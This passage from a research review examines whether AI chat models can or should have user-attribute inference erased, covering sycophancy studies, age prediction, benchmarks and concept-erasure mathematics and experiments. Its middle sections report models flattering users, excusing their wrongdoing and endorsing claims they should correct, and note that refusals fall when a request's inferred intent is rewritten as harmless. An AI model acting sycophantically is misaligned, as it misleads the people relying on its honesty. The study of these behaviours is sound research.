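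Emotional support is harder to assess. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) compared answers from eight models that handle both images and text, with and without the user's background. Without it, the models' empathy was shallow, and they tended to suggest a generic hotline when a service for people in the user's situation would have been more useful. Scores for tailoring the answer to the user fell almost to the bottom of the scale, as expected when the models had nothing to tailor it to. No model reliably inferred a user's hidden vulnerabilities from the image and conversation alone, so on this task the models benefited mainly from what they were told. Removing attribute inference alone would therefore do little harm here, although a model would still need to recognise distress in a message.

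### Where information about the user makes answers worse

Knowing what people believe also makes it easier to tell them what they want to hear. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*, and several have tested whether information about the user increases it.

Kelley and Riedl had GPT-4o write 500 descriptions of invented users, with details such as age, education and personality. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without a randomly chosen description. A judge model then compared each pair of answers, so a score of 50% means the description made no difference.

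When users wanted personal advice, the answer written with a description of the user accepted their view of the problem more than the other answer did in only 27% of pairs. Models given a description therefore challenged users more, but they also hedged more and offered more emotional validation. A second set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only cases where readers had decided they did. The description again softened the tone but had no consistent effect on how much blame the models assigned.

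In debates, by contrast, models given a description of the user were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. In the one model tested for this, a few demographic facts were enough to produce the effect, but irrelevant, non-personal text had no effect. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models have learned different habits for different roles, using what they know about a person to diagnose the problem when acting as an adviser and to avoid conflict when acting as a peer. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it directly.

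They also ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. Describing the opponent to the defending copy did not significantly increase how often it switched sides. It switched more often when the opponent included invented personal experiences in its arguments. But this also changed the arguments themselves, so the defender may have been responding to the stories rather than to its model of the opponent.

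Invented users may not resemble real ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the person asking. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. Some prompts included a student's real conversations, and others included a memory profile that a model had created from them.

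| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with real conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after computer-generated conversations that contained no information about the user, so some of its increase did not come from user modelling. With no context, the models still excused the user in 30% to 73% of answers, so withholding information about users would not have prevented those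 answers.

In a second part of the study, which gives more direct evidence about inference, the students rated how closely explanations of US policy issues matched their own political views. Access to a student's conversations made the explanations match better only when the model could infer the student's politics accurately. In those cases, the match improved by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

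In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user and designed to elicit such agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was weaker when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message.

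A profile of the wrong person made little difference, which seems to conflict with Kelley and Riedl's debates, where a random description was enough to have an effect. One likely reason is that the debate prompts contained nothing else about the user for the description to contradict, whereas each message here was written to suit a particular person. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can be more open to an opinion without endorsing it.

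The message itself affected inappropriate agreement more than the profile did. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it. This 20-point gap is about three times the average effect of the profile, and deleting stored profiles would not change it.

Models also change their positions when they debate real people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people read a statement on a controversial topic, debated it with a standard chatbot, or debated it with a chatbot that knew about their background. The chatbots moved towards the people's positions, while the people barely changed their minds. Personalisation made both shifts larger.

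Some harm comes from using information about the user where it isn't relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether models can identify when a remembered preference should affect an answer, and found accuracy gaps of 40% to 90% between mainstream models and humans. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalised models often repeat a user's earlier claims in place of the facts. It attributes this to an overlap in the hidden states between the direction that represents the user's preferences and those that represent factual knowledge. If so, erasing the preference direction could also make the model's factual answers more or less accurate.

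Sycophancy is therefore a reason to limit what models do with information about users, but a weak reason to remove user modelling altogether. GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus received the same information as the other models tested and became barely more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the narrower remedy of leaving profiles out when a task calls for correcting the user. Removing user modelling would also remove the extra willingness to challenge people that Kelley and Riedl found in personal advice.

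### What safety would lose

Whether a model refuses a request depends partly on what it infers about the user. In *Who's Asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that how readily a safety-trained model produced harmful content depended heavily on what kind of person it took the user to be. Similarly, Holmov and colleagues found that refusals fell when they rewrote the inferred intent as harmless.

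It is unclear how a model would behave if it could not infer a user's intent. It might treat everyone as the harmless average user that Holmov and colleagues found, and so refuse less often. A developer could compensate by having the model judge requests on their wording alone, but a nurse and a poisoner can ask about the same overdose in the same words, so the model would have to refuse both or answer both.

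Background information can also mislead a model about a user's intent. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that remember earlier conversations and found that a harmless history can lead them to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For those requests, a model that ignored the history would be safer.

Harmless requests carry risks too, because advice that suits one person can hurt another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how safely GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and finance questions. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of potential users, some of whom were in poor health, in debt or isolated. A judge model scored the safety of each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile. Considering the profile lowered the score from 5 out of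 7 to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable users, but left it unchanged or raised it for the least vulnerable.

The researchers then included up to five facts about the user in the question, which raised the score for the most vulnerable users to almost 4. So the models gave safer advice when they knew more about the user, but this did not make up the whole difference. No human experts checked the judge's scores, and Kempermann and colleagues caution against relying on the exact numbers.

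Some companies deliberately infer traits to protect people. OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflict. It began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the user's stated age, the account's age and the times of day it is active. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the stricter settings. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed these accounts in a separate version of the product, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

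The system can overrule a date of birth the user has given. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may also consider the general topics a person discusses. Adults can leave the teenage version by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, and OpenAI then stops predicting their age. The page states that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adults the system had put in the teenage version.

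This system appears to be separate from the model that writes the replies. If so, a developer could erase age from the chat model's hidden states and still estimate it from account data. Teenagers would keep their protections, but users would gain little privacy, because the company would still be inferring their age. People who run a downloaded model often have no account data, so the conversation may be their only evidence that a user is a child.

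An age estimate also can't protect anyone unless the safeguards work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s. On more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent. Because these accounts were already linked to a parent, uncertainty about age is unlikely to explain the missing alerts.

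### Why standard benchmarks would miss much of the damage

After altering a model, developers usually check that its benchmark scores have held up. A general-knowledge test such as MMLU-Pro is a poor check on whether removing user modelling has made a model less helpful. The test's questions have the same answer for everyone, so a model could lose its ability to model users and become a worse tutor while getting the same score. This is an inference from how the test works, not an experimental result.

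A tutoring benchmark might not catch the problem either. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly grade the quality of the tutor's moves, such as whether it gives a good hint. Few test whether the move suits what the particular learner knows, so a tutor that gave every learner the same excellent hint could score well.

Personalisation benchmarks come closer, but some of them supply the information about the user that the model may have lost the ability to infer. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) gives the model a written description of the user and tests whether it can tailor an answer to it. A model that could no longer infer anything about users, but could still read a description, would pass. *P-ContextBench* (2026) is more demanding because it scatters the clues through months of an invented person's app records, so the model must infer the person's habits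 and goals before it can use them.

Safety tests have a similar gap. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* notes that the standard tests present a harmful request with no conversation history and assume that the request alone reveals the intent. Such tests could not show whether a model had stopped using the rest of a conversation to tell a nurse from a poisoner. Kempermann and colleagues also found that a judge who knows nothing about the user will pass advice that is unsafe for them.

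Giving the judge the user's history does not fully solve this. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judge models on 403 scenarios and found them unreliable even with the full history. They did worst on answers that made too little use of what the model knew about the user, which is the fault that removing user modelling would cause. The judges often noticed a fault in these answers but mistook it for too much personalisation. A developer who trusted them might conclude that the removal had not gone far enough.

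The judges did much better when they compared two answers than when they scored one alone. A developer could therefore show them replies from before and after the removal side by side, along with the user's history. For tutoring, it may be better to test the student. *AdaTutor* did this with simulated students, who solved 5% of a set of 300 new maths problems before receiving relevant feedback and 68% afterwards, without access to the teaching dialogue. If a tutor could no longer tell what its students misunderstood, that gain should shrink, even if the tutor could still solve every problem.

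## What mathematics says about erasing an attribute from hidden states

A developer can try to remove an attribute such as age by editing a model's hidden states as it runs, without retraining it. Researchers call this *representation erasure* or *concept erasure*. Unlike most ways of removing an ability, it comes with proofs about what an edit achieves and what damage any complete edit must do.

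Most of the proofs concern linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and assigns a class based on whether the total passes a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the total measures how far a hidden state lies along it. Removing that direction from every hidden state makes all the totals the same, so the classifier assigns every user to the same class.

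### Three ways to remove a direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the hidden states.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited hidden states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

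Removing a direction is simple arithmetic. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (2, 1) has a weighted total of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the hidden state leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted total is 0.

INLP needs several rounds because more than one direction can contain information about the same attribute. In a made-up example, a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is the formality score of the message's subject, plus 1 if the writer is an adult or minus 1 if a child. The second is the formality score alone. Adults and children are equally common in this example and write about equally formal subjects. At formality 3, an adult's hidden state is (4, 3) and a child's is (2, 3).

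The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, and it is always right. Removing its direction replaces both numbers with their average, which gives (3.5, 3.5) for the adult and (2.5, 2.5) for the child. Adults still have higher numbers on average, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension and leaves nothing.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. They proposed treating erasure as a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that may remove at most k directions:

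min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(attribute of person n, prediction from θ · P xₙ)

Here xₙ is the hidden state for person n, and the loss is the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. The classifier is trained to minimize the total loss, and the projection to maximize it. The algorithm, R-LACE, alternates small steps between the two. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE searches a larger set that includes the averages. The developer chooses k, ideally the smallest number that reduces the classifier to guessing. In the example, k = 1 is enough, and the solution sets the first number to zero.

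Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that neither repeated training nor a game is necessary. Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, computes the edit directly from averages and correlations in the data:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average hidden state μ. The matrix W then rescales the result so that its numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is called whitening. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the attribute, which for a yes-or-no attribute lies along a single direction. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original hidden state. LEACE makes the smallest change to the hidden states, measured by average squared distance, of any edit that multiplies by a matrix, adds a constant and achieves the same guarantee.

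| State of the example | Adult, formality 3 | Child, formality 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
| INLP, one round | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| R-LACE | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

LEACE does best here because it can use the second number to work out what the first would have been without the age signal. A simpler method, Mean Projection, removes the direction that joins the two groups' average hidden states, and in this example it gives the same result as R-LACE. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that, in tests on word representations, this one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

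### What linear guardedness guarantees

LEACE guarantees *linear guardedness*, which means that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute from the hidden states has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, which developers use to train most classifiers.

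Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. Suppose adults and children have the same mean, and take any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group cannot increase either group's average loss. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction is the prediction at its mean hidden state. Both groups share that mean, so everyone now has the same prediction. Therefore, for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

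Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the best constant guess slightly in the direction of the difference lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

The theorem makes erasure easy to compute, but it also weakens a common check, which is whether a linear probe can still recover the attribute. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE makes the class means equal on the data used to fit it, so a standard linear probe trained to its optimum on that same data must give everyone the same score. The probe's failure is therefore no evidence about other conversations. On new data the means match only approximately, and the mismatch tends to grow with the number of dimensions in the hidden state relative to the number of examples.

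### Four points that LEACE leaves alone

Hidden states can reveal an attribute even when their mean is the same for each of its values. Suppose there are four equally likely hidden states, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the attribute is whether the two signs agree. The mean is (0, 0) both for the states whose signs agree and for those whose signs don't, so the attribute is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they don't, so it reveals the attribute every time.

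A mistaken belief could have this structure. Let the first number be 1 if the user thinks a statement is true and −1 if the user thinks it is false, and let the second be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is not. The two numbers then have opposite signs exactly when the user is wrong. Real hidden states may represent mistakes differently, but if a model stored the loan-letter user's mistake about interest this way, LEACE would leave it intact.

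A linear rule can still reach 75% accuracy on these points, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule "the signs agree if the two numbers add up to more than 1" is right about (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but wrong about (−1, −1). This does not contradict the theorem, because linear guardedness limits convex loss rather than accuracy. The sum is on the correct side of the threshold by 1 at three points and on the wrong side by 3 at the fourth. Using the sum minus 1 as the score in a logistic prediction gives an average cross-entropy of about 1.00, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time.

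The gap between loss and accuracy can be far larger. Suppose the hidden state is a single number. Of 100 adults, 99 have the value 1 and one has −99. Of 100 children, 99 have −1 and one has 99. Both groups have a mean of zero, so LEACE again changes nothing, but a classifier that guesses "adult" for positive numbers and "child" for negative ones is right for 198 of the 200 people.

Making the class means almost equal is also risky, because a linear rule can still be perfectly accurate, which exactly equal means would rule out. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability only slightly above one half. At 51%, its cross-entropy is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 for guessing, but its accuracy is 100%. *Null It Out* had defined guardedness by accuracy, and the four points are not guarded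 under that stricter definition.

### What a later classifier can recover

A chat model's choice of words might depend on an attribute that no linear probe can find. *Log-linear Guardedness* examines the simplest case, in which a single downstream classifier takes the hidden states as input after the attribute has been erased.

If that classifier only answers yes or no, its answers cannot leak the attribute, under certain assumptions. Anyone guessing the attribute from those answers can only assign a guess to each one, and the classifier combined with that assignment is another linear rule on the hidden states with a yes-or-no threshold. The proof therefore requires that no such rule can predict the attribute. The four points fail this condition, because one such rule is right about three of them.

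The paper also gives a version in terms of accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and no linear rule predicts the group with more than 51% accuracy, the shares of the two groups that receive a "yes" can differ by at most about 2 percentage points.

With more than two possible answers, the protection can fail completely. A softmax classifier computes a linear score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities that strongly favour the highest. For the four points, use these four scores:

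5(x₁ + x₂), 5(−x₁ + x₂), 5(−x₁ − x₂), 5(x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1) the scores are 10, 0, −10 and 0, and the first answer has a probability above 99.9%. At each of the other points, a different answer has a probability that high. The classifier's answer therefore identifies the point, and so whether the signs agree. This is possible even though every score is linear, because choosing the largest of the four is a nonlinear step.

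Language models choose each token with a softmax over their whole vocabulary, so an attribute can still affect the words even if it is linearly erased just before that step. A mathematical construction shows that such a leak is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell deliberately trained softmax classifiers to recover gender from representations of biographies after it had been linearly erased, and four to eight possible answers were enough to recover almost all of the information.

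### Erasing the attribute from every classifier

An eraser must make hidden states statistically independent of the attribute to prevent every possible classifier from recovering it. If the attribute is whether the user is a child or an adult, each hidden state must be equally likely for both. Replacing the hidden states with random numbers would achieve this but also destroy all other information, so the useful question is how much of that information an eraser can preserve.

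*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a limit on how much information can survive erasure when there are finitely many possible hidden states and none occurs with more than one value of the attribute. If X is the original hidden state and A is the attribute, at most H(X|A) bits can survive. H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

The four points satisfy those conditions. Identifying a point takes two bits, or one if the attribute is already known, so at most one bit can survive erasing the attribute. Deleting the second number, which is a single projection, keeps that one bit and erases the attribute completely, because the first number is positive half the time whether or not the signs agree. LEACE does not find this projection because it uses only differences between means.

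In the version about beliefs, the first number represents what the user thinks and the second represents what is true. Together they reveal whether the user is mistaken, so an eraser that hides this cannot keep both. If it deletes one, the model could still repeat the user's opinion or state the fact, depending on which number is left, but it could not compare the two to correct the user.

The paper's method reaches the limit when the groups' distributions match after relabelling, as they do here. When they don't match, the method still erases the attribute but keeps less of the other information. Using it also requires knowing the distributions, which are hard to estimate for hidden states with thousands of numbers.

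Some earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure extended the hidden state with products and other combinations of its numbers, then applied linear erasure to the longer list of numbers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why this is not enough. For the four points, one could add the product as a third number, and linear erasure would delete it. But the two original numbers would still be there, and an attacker could multiply them again.

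The erasure method Obliviator trains a network to reduce a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is based on correlations between a wide range of functions of the hidden state and functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, its true value is zero only if the two are independent. In practice, researchers estimate HSIC from a limited sample and have to assume that any dependence is reasonably smooth. The optimisation has no exact solution, so Obliviator approaches it in stages.

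*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) sets out conditions under which nonlinear erasure would be perfect. An encoder network turns the hidden state into an erased version, and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the original from the erased version and the attribute. Training also penalises dependence between the erased version and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the erased version doesn't need to contain it for the rebuilding to be accurate.

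The guarantee rests on five conditions:

- The attribute and some other content together determine the hidden state.
- Different combinations of the two always produce different hidden states.
- The other content is statistically independent of the attribute.
- The decoder rebuilds every hidden state perfectly.
- The erased version is independent of the attribute across the whole population, not just the training sample.

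If all five conditions hold, the erased version contains no information about the attribute and keeps as much information about the hidden state as any version without the attribute could. The four points can meet these conditions if the encoder passes on the first number and the decoder recovers the second from that number and whether the two signs agree.

For a user model, the hardest condition to meet is that the other content be independent of the attribute. Vocabulary, schooling and the need for simple wording, for example, all vary with age. Simai and colleagues accept that when the other content reveals the attribute, no method can keep all of that content and also hide the attribute. In their simulation, a small amount of dependence caused only a small loss. They also note that training may never reach the ideal conditions, so the method may not produce the perfect result the theorem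 describes.

### Why later layers can work the attribute out again

Suppose a developer erases age from the hidden states at one layer in the middle of a chat model. Belrose and colleagues note that the later layers cannot use an attribute if no classifier about as powerful as those layers can predict it. Linear classifiers are much less powerful, so the later layers may still be able to use age even when no linear classifier can predict it.

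In the four-point example, two neurons in a later layer are enough to recover the attribute. One common type of artificial neuron computes a weighted sum, outputs it if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. If one neuron computes the sum x₁ + x₂ and another computes −x₁ − x₂, their outputs add up to 2 when the signs of x₁ and x₂ agree and 0 when they disagree. The class means were equal before this layer and differ after it, so a simple probe can read the attribute again.

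Other tokens can also bring the attribute back. Suppose the developer removes age from the hidden state of only the last token in the loan letter. The hidden states at "exams" and "van" still carry clues about age, and the next layer can copy those clues to the last token through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

Erasing age from each token separately is not enough either, even if every erasure is perfect. For example, one token's hidden state could contain the first number of the four-point example and another's could contain the second. Neither number alone gives any information about whether the signs agree, so a perfect eraser working on one token at a time would leave both unchanged. A later layer could then combine them to recover age.

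Erasure at a single layer is certain to work only if all the tokens' hidden states, taken together, are independent of the attribute. Later layers have no other source of information about the conversation, and no computation can recover information that is absent from its input. But the eraser would have to alter everything in the conversation associated with age. For the loan letter, that would include the exams, which the model might then be unable to mention.

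Belrose and colleagues proposed a less demanding response, concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn to remove linear traces of the attribute each time they reappear. In the four-point example, it would delete the output of the two neurons, but x₁ and x₂ would remain, and the next layer could repeat the calculation. The softmax that chooses the next token could still use x₁ and x₂ after the last erasure. Scrubbing makes the attribute harder to use, because no layer receives it in linear form from the one before, but the information needed to compute the attribute remains.

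### The price of complete independence

If an eraser did achieve independence, some users would get worse answers. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a minimum for the combined error of yes-or-no decisions based on a representation that is independent of which of two groups a person belongs to. The two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom "yes" is correct.

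Suppose simple wording suits 90% of children and 20% of adults, and a model whose hidden states contain no information about age decides for each user whether to use it. The two percentages differ by 70 points, so the model's error rates for children and adults must add up to at least 70%.

The proof is short. Because the representation is independent of age, the model must use simple wording for the same share p of children and adults. Simple wording suits 90% of children and 20% of adults, so the error rate is at least |p − 0.9| for children and at least |p − 0.2| for adults. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.7, whatever the value of p.

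The developer can choose how to divide the errors between adults and children. If p is 0.2, the model could in principle be right about every adult, but it would be wrong about at least 70% of children. If p is 0.55, it would be wrong about at least 35% of each group. Whatever p is, at least one group will have an error rate of 35% or more.

An overall accuracy score could hide this. If 5% of users are children, a model that is wrong about 70% of them and right about every adult has an overall error rate of just 3.5%.

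The bound applies even to a model that doesn't try to guess age. A model that accurately noticed who needed simple wording, perhaps because they said so, would use it for 90% of children and 20% of adults. Its choices would carry information about age, violating the independence requirement. Relaxing that requirement lowers the minimum only gradually. If the model may use simple wording 10 percentage points more often for children than for adults, the minimum falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

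The bound does not apply when the base rates are equal. For example, erasing gender need not make a model worse at deciding whether to explain a term that men and women are equally likely to know. The bound also weights both kinds of error equally, whereas Ross and colleagues found that pitching arguments too low for adults did more harm than pitching them too high.

### Protecting one task, and what still leaks

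Linear erasure demands less than independence, so it can cost less, but it still damages tasks that are correlated with the attribute. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed a projection that protects one chosen task. They called it SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE. The projection P has to satisfy two equations:

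P × Cov(hidden state, attribute) = 0

P × Cov(hidden state, task) = Cov(hidden state, task)

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. The first equation gives the same linear guardedness as LEACE. The second keeps the linear relationship between the hidden states and the task unchanged. Of all the projections that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the hidden states least.

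Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero and equal variance. Age is correlated only with the first, while the need for simple wording is equally correlated with both. LEACE sets the first number to zero, so (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). SPLICE replaces the first number with a copy of the second, so (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). Neither result has any linear relationship with age. But if a later layer estimates the need for simple wording by adding the two numbers, LEACE halves the covariance between that sum and the need, while SPLICE leaves it unchanged.

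SPLICE adds no information, since the first number is now only a copy of the second. A new classifier trained after LEACE could get the same result by doubling its weight on the second number. Holsteg and colleagues proved more generally that a linear classifier retrained after erasure, without any penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions with both methods. SPLICE helps when the later layers are left unchanged, as they usually are when someone edits a finished chat model.

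However, SPLICE changes the hidden states more than LEACE does. The average squared change in the example is twice as large, which may harm other tasks. SPLICE cannot work if the hidden states' covariance with the attribute points in the same direction as their covariance with the task. It sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and Holsteg and colleagues have no theory of when it should do better than LEACE. The developer also has to name the task in advance and supply labelled examples of it, which is difficult for a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

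SPLICE also leaves a leak that LEACE shares, as He and colleagues proved. Imagine a linear score for the need for simple wording that is 1 for everyone who needs it and 0 for everyone else. Using the same base rates as before, children score 0.9 on average and adults 0.2. Linear guardedness requires those averages to be equal. One way to achieve that is to lower every child's score by 0.7:

| | Needs simple wording | Does not need it | Group average |
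|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Adults | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The averages now match, but among people who need simple wording, the score separates children from adults perfectly, which it could not do at all before the erasure. The score is also a worse measure of who needs simple wording, because a child who needs it now scores only 0.3 above an adult who does not, down from 1.

Real erasers do not shift scores this neatly, but He et al. showed that the conflict is unavoidable. If the task and the attribute are correlated, and the hidden states keep a linear signal for the task, then linear guardedness over the whole population leaves some linear information about the attribute among people with the same task label. *Null It Out* had already warned that even when a whole dataset is guarded for gender, the nurses in it might not be.

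Task-Conditional LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes age differences only among people with the same need for simple wording. Children and adults would keep their original scores of 1 and 0, so an observer could still guess that someone who needs simple wording is probably a child. On the data used to fit the method, a linear predictor could extract nothing more about age from the hidden states. This would suit a developer who accepts that helping children reveals something about who is a child, but not one who wants to hide age from an advertiser entirely.

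A developer also can't combine the two kinds of erasure without making the model unable to do the task. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about the group both overall and among people with the same outcome removes every signal that could predict the outcome. A model edited this way would have no information left about who needs simple wording.

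## Experiments that erase attributes from text representations

The theorems don't settle how much of an attribute an attacker can still recover from real text after erasure, or how much useful information erasure also removes. Many experiments measure both on the same collection of short web biographies, each labeled with a profession and a gender. The aim is to erase gender while keeping profession.

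### The biographies test

The collection contains about 400,000 biographies of people in 28 professions. In the standard test, researchers feed each biography to BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, and use a single hidden state from its last layer to represent the whole text. They apply an eraser to these hidden states, then train two new classifiers on the results, one to guess gender and one to guess profession. Always guessing "male" would be right about 54% of the time, and always guessing "professor" about 30%.

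Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP and R-LACE in this way, with a linear probe for gender:

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction removed | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions removed | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction removed | 52.5% | 78.9% |

After R-LACE removed one direction, the gender probe did no better than guessing, and profession accuracy barely changed. INLP had to remove about 100 directions, which lowered profession accuracy by 7 percentage points, so most of that loss was unnecessary.

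LEACE did about as well as R-LACE and ran roughly a hundred times faster. According to *LEACE*, a linear probe predicted gender no better than guessing after the edit, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The edit also made the profession classifier fairer, narrowing the typical gap between its accuracy for women and men in the same profession from 20 percentage points to 8. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited hidden states, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 16 points. The refitted classifier was probably using gender differences among people in the same profession, which linear guardedness allows.

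Nonlinear probes can still recover much of what these methods hide. Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent one word, to erase whether a word is more associated with women or with men. The accuracy of linear classifiers fell from 100% to almost 50%, but two kinds of nonlinear classifier were still right more than 90% of the time.

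*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a small neural network could still recover the erased attribute after R-LACE or INLP. On word vectors, the network was right 96% of the time after R-LACE and 86% after INLP. On BERT's hidden states for a set of tweets, the network's accuracy at guessing the writer's race fell from 88% to 82% after R-LACE and to 70% after INLP. Random guessing would give about 50%. INLP probably did better because it removed more, deleting 90 of the 300 dimensions in the word vectors.

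The test of LEACE on biographies used only a linear attacker. LEACE removes a single direction in this test, as R-LACE did, so a nonlinear attacker would probably do well against LEACE too.

These results are older and come from a model much smaller than current chatbots. The biographies are also an easy case for a gender classifier because a biography normally refers to its subject as "he" or "she", so that test mostly concerns an attribute the text states directly. The tweets come closer to testing attribute inference, since their race labels are themselves guesses based on dialect.

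### Scrubbing every layer of a language model

The biographies test edits one hidden state after the model has finished processing the text. Concept scrubbing edits hidden states while the model runs, applying LEACE at every layer in turn. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from two families of open language models, LLaMA and Pythia. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

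They measured the damage in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower scores are better. The last column shows the score for predicting each token from its overall frequency, without context.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
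| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information made every model much worse at predicting text, while removing random directions had almost no effect. After the scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text less well than a table of token frequencies would.

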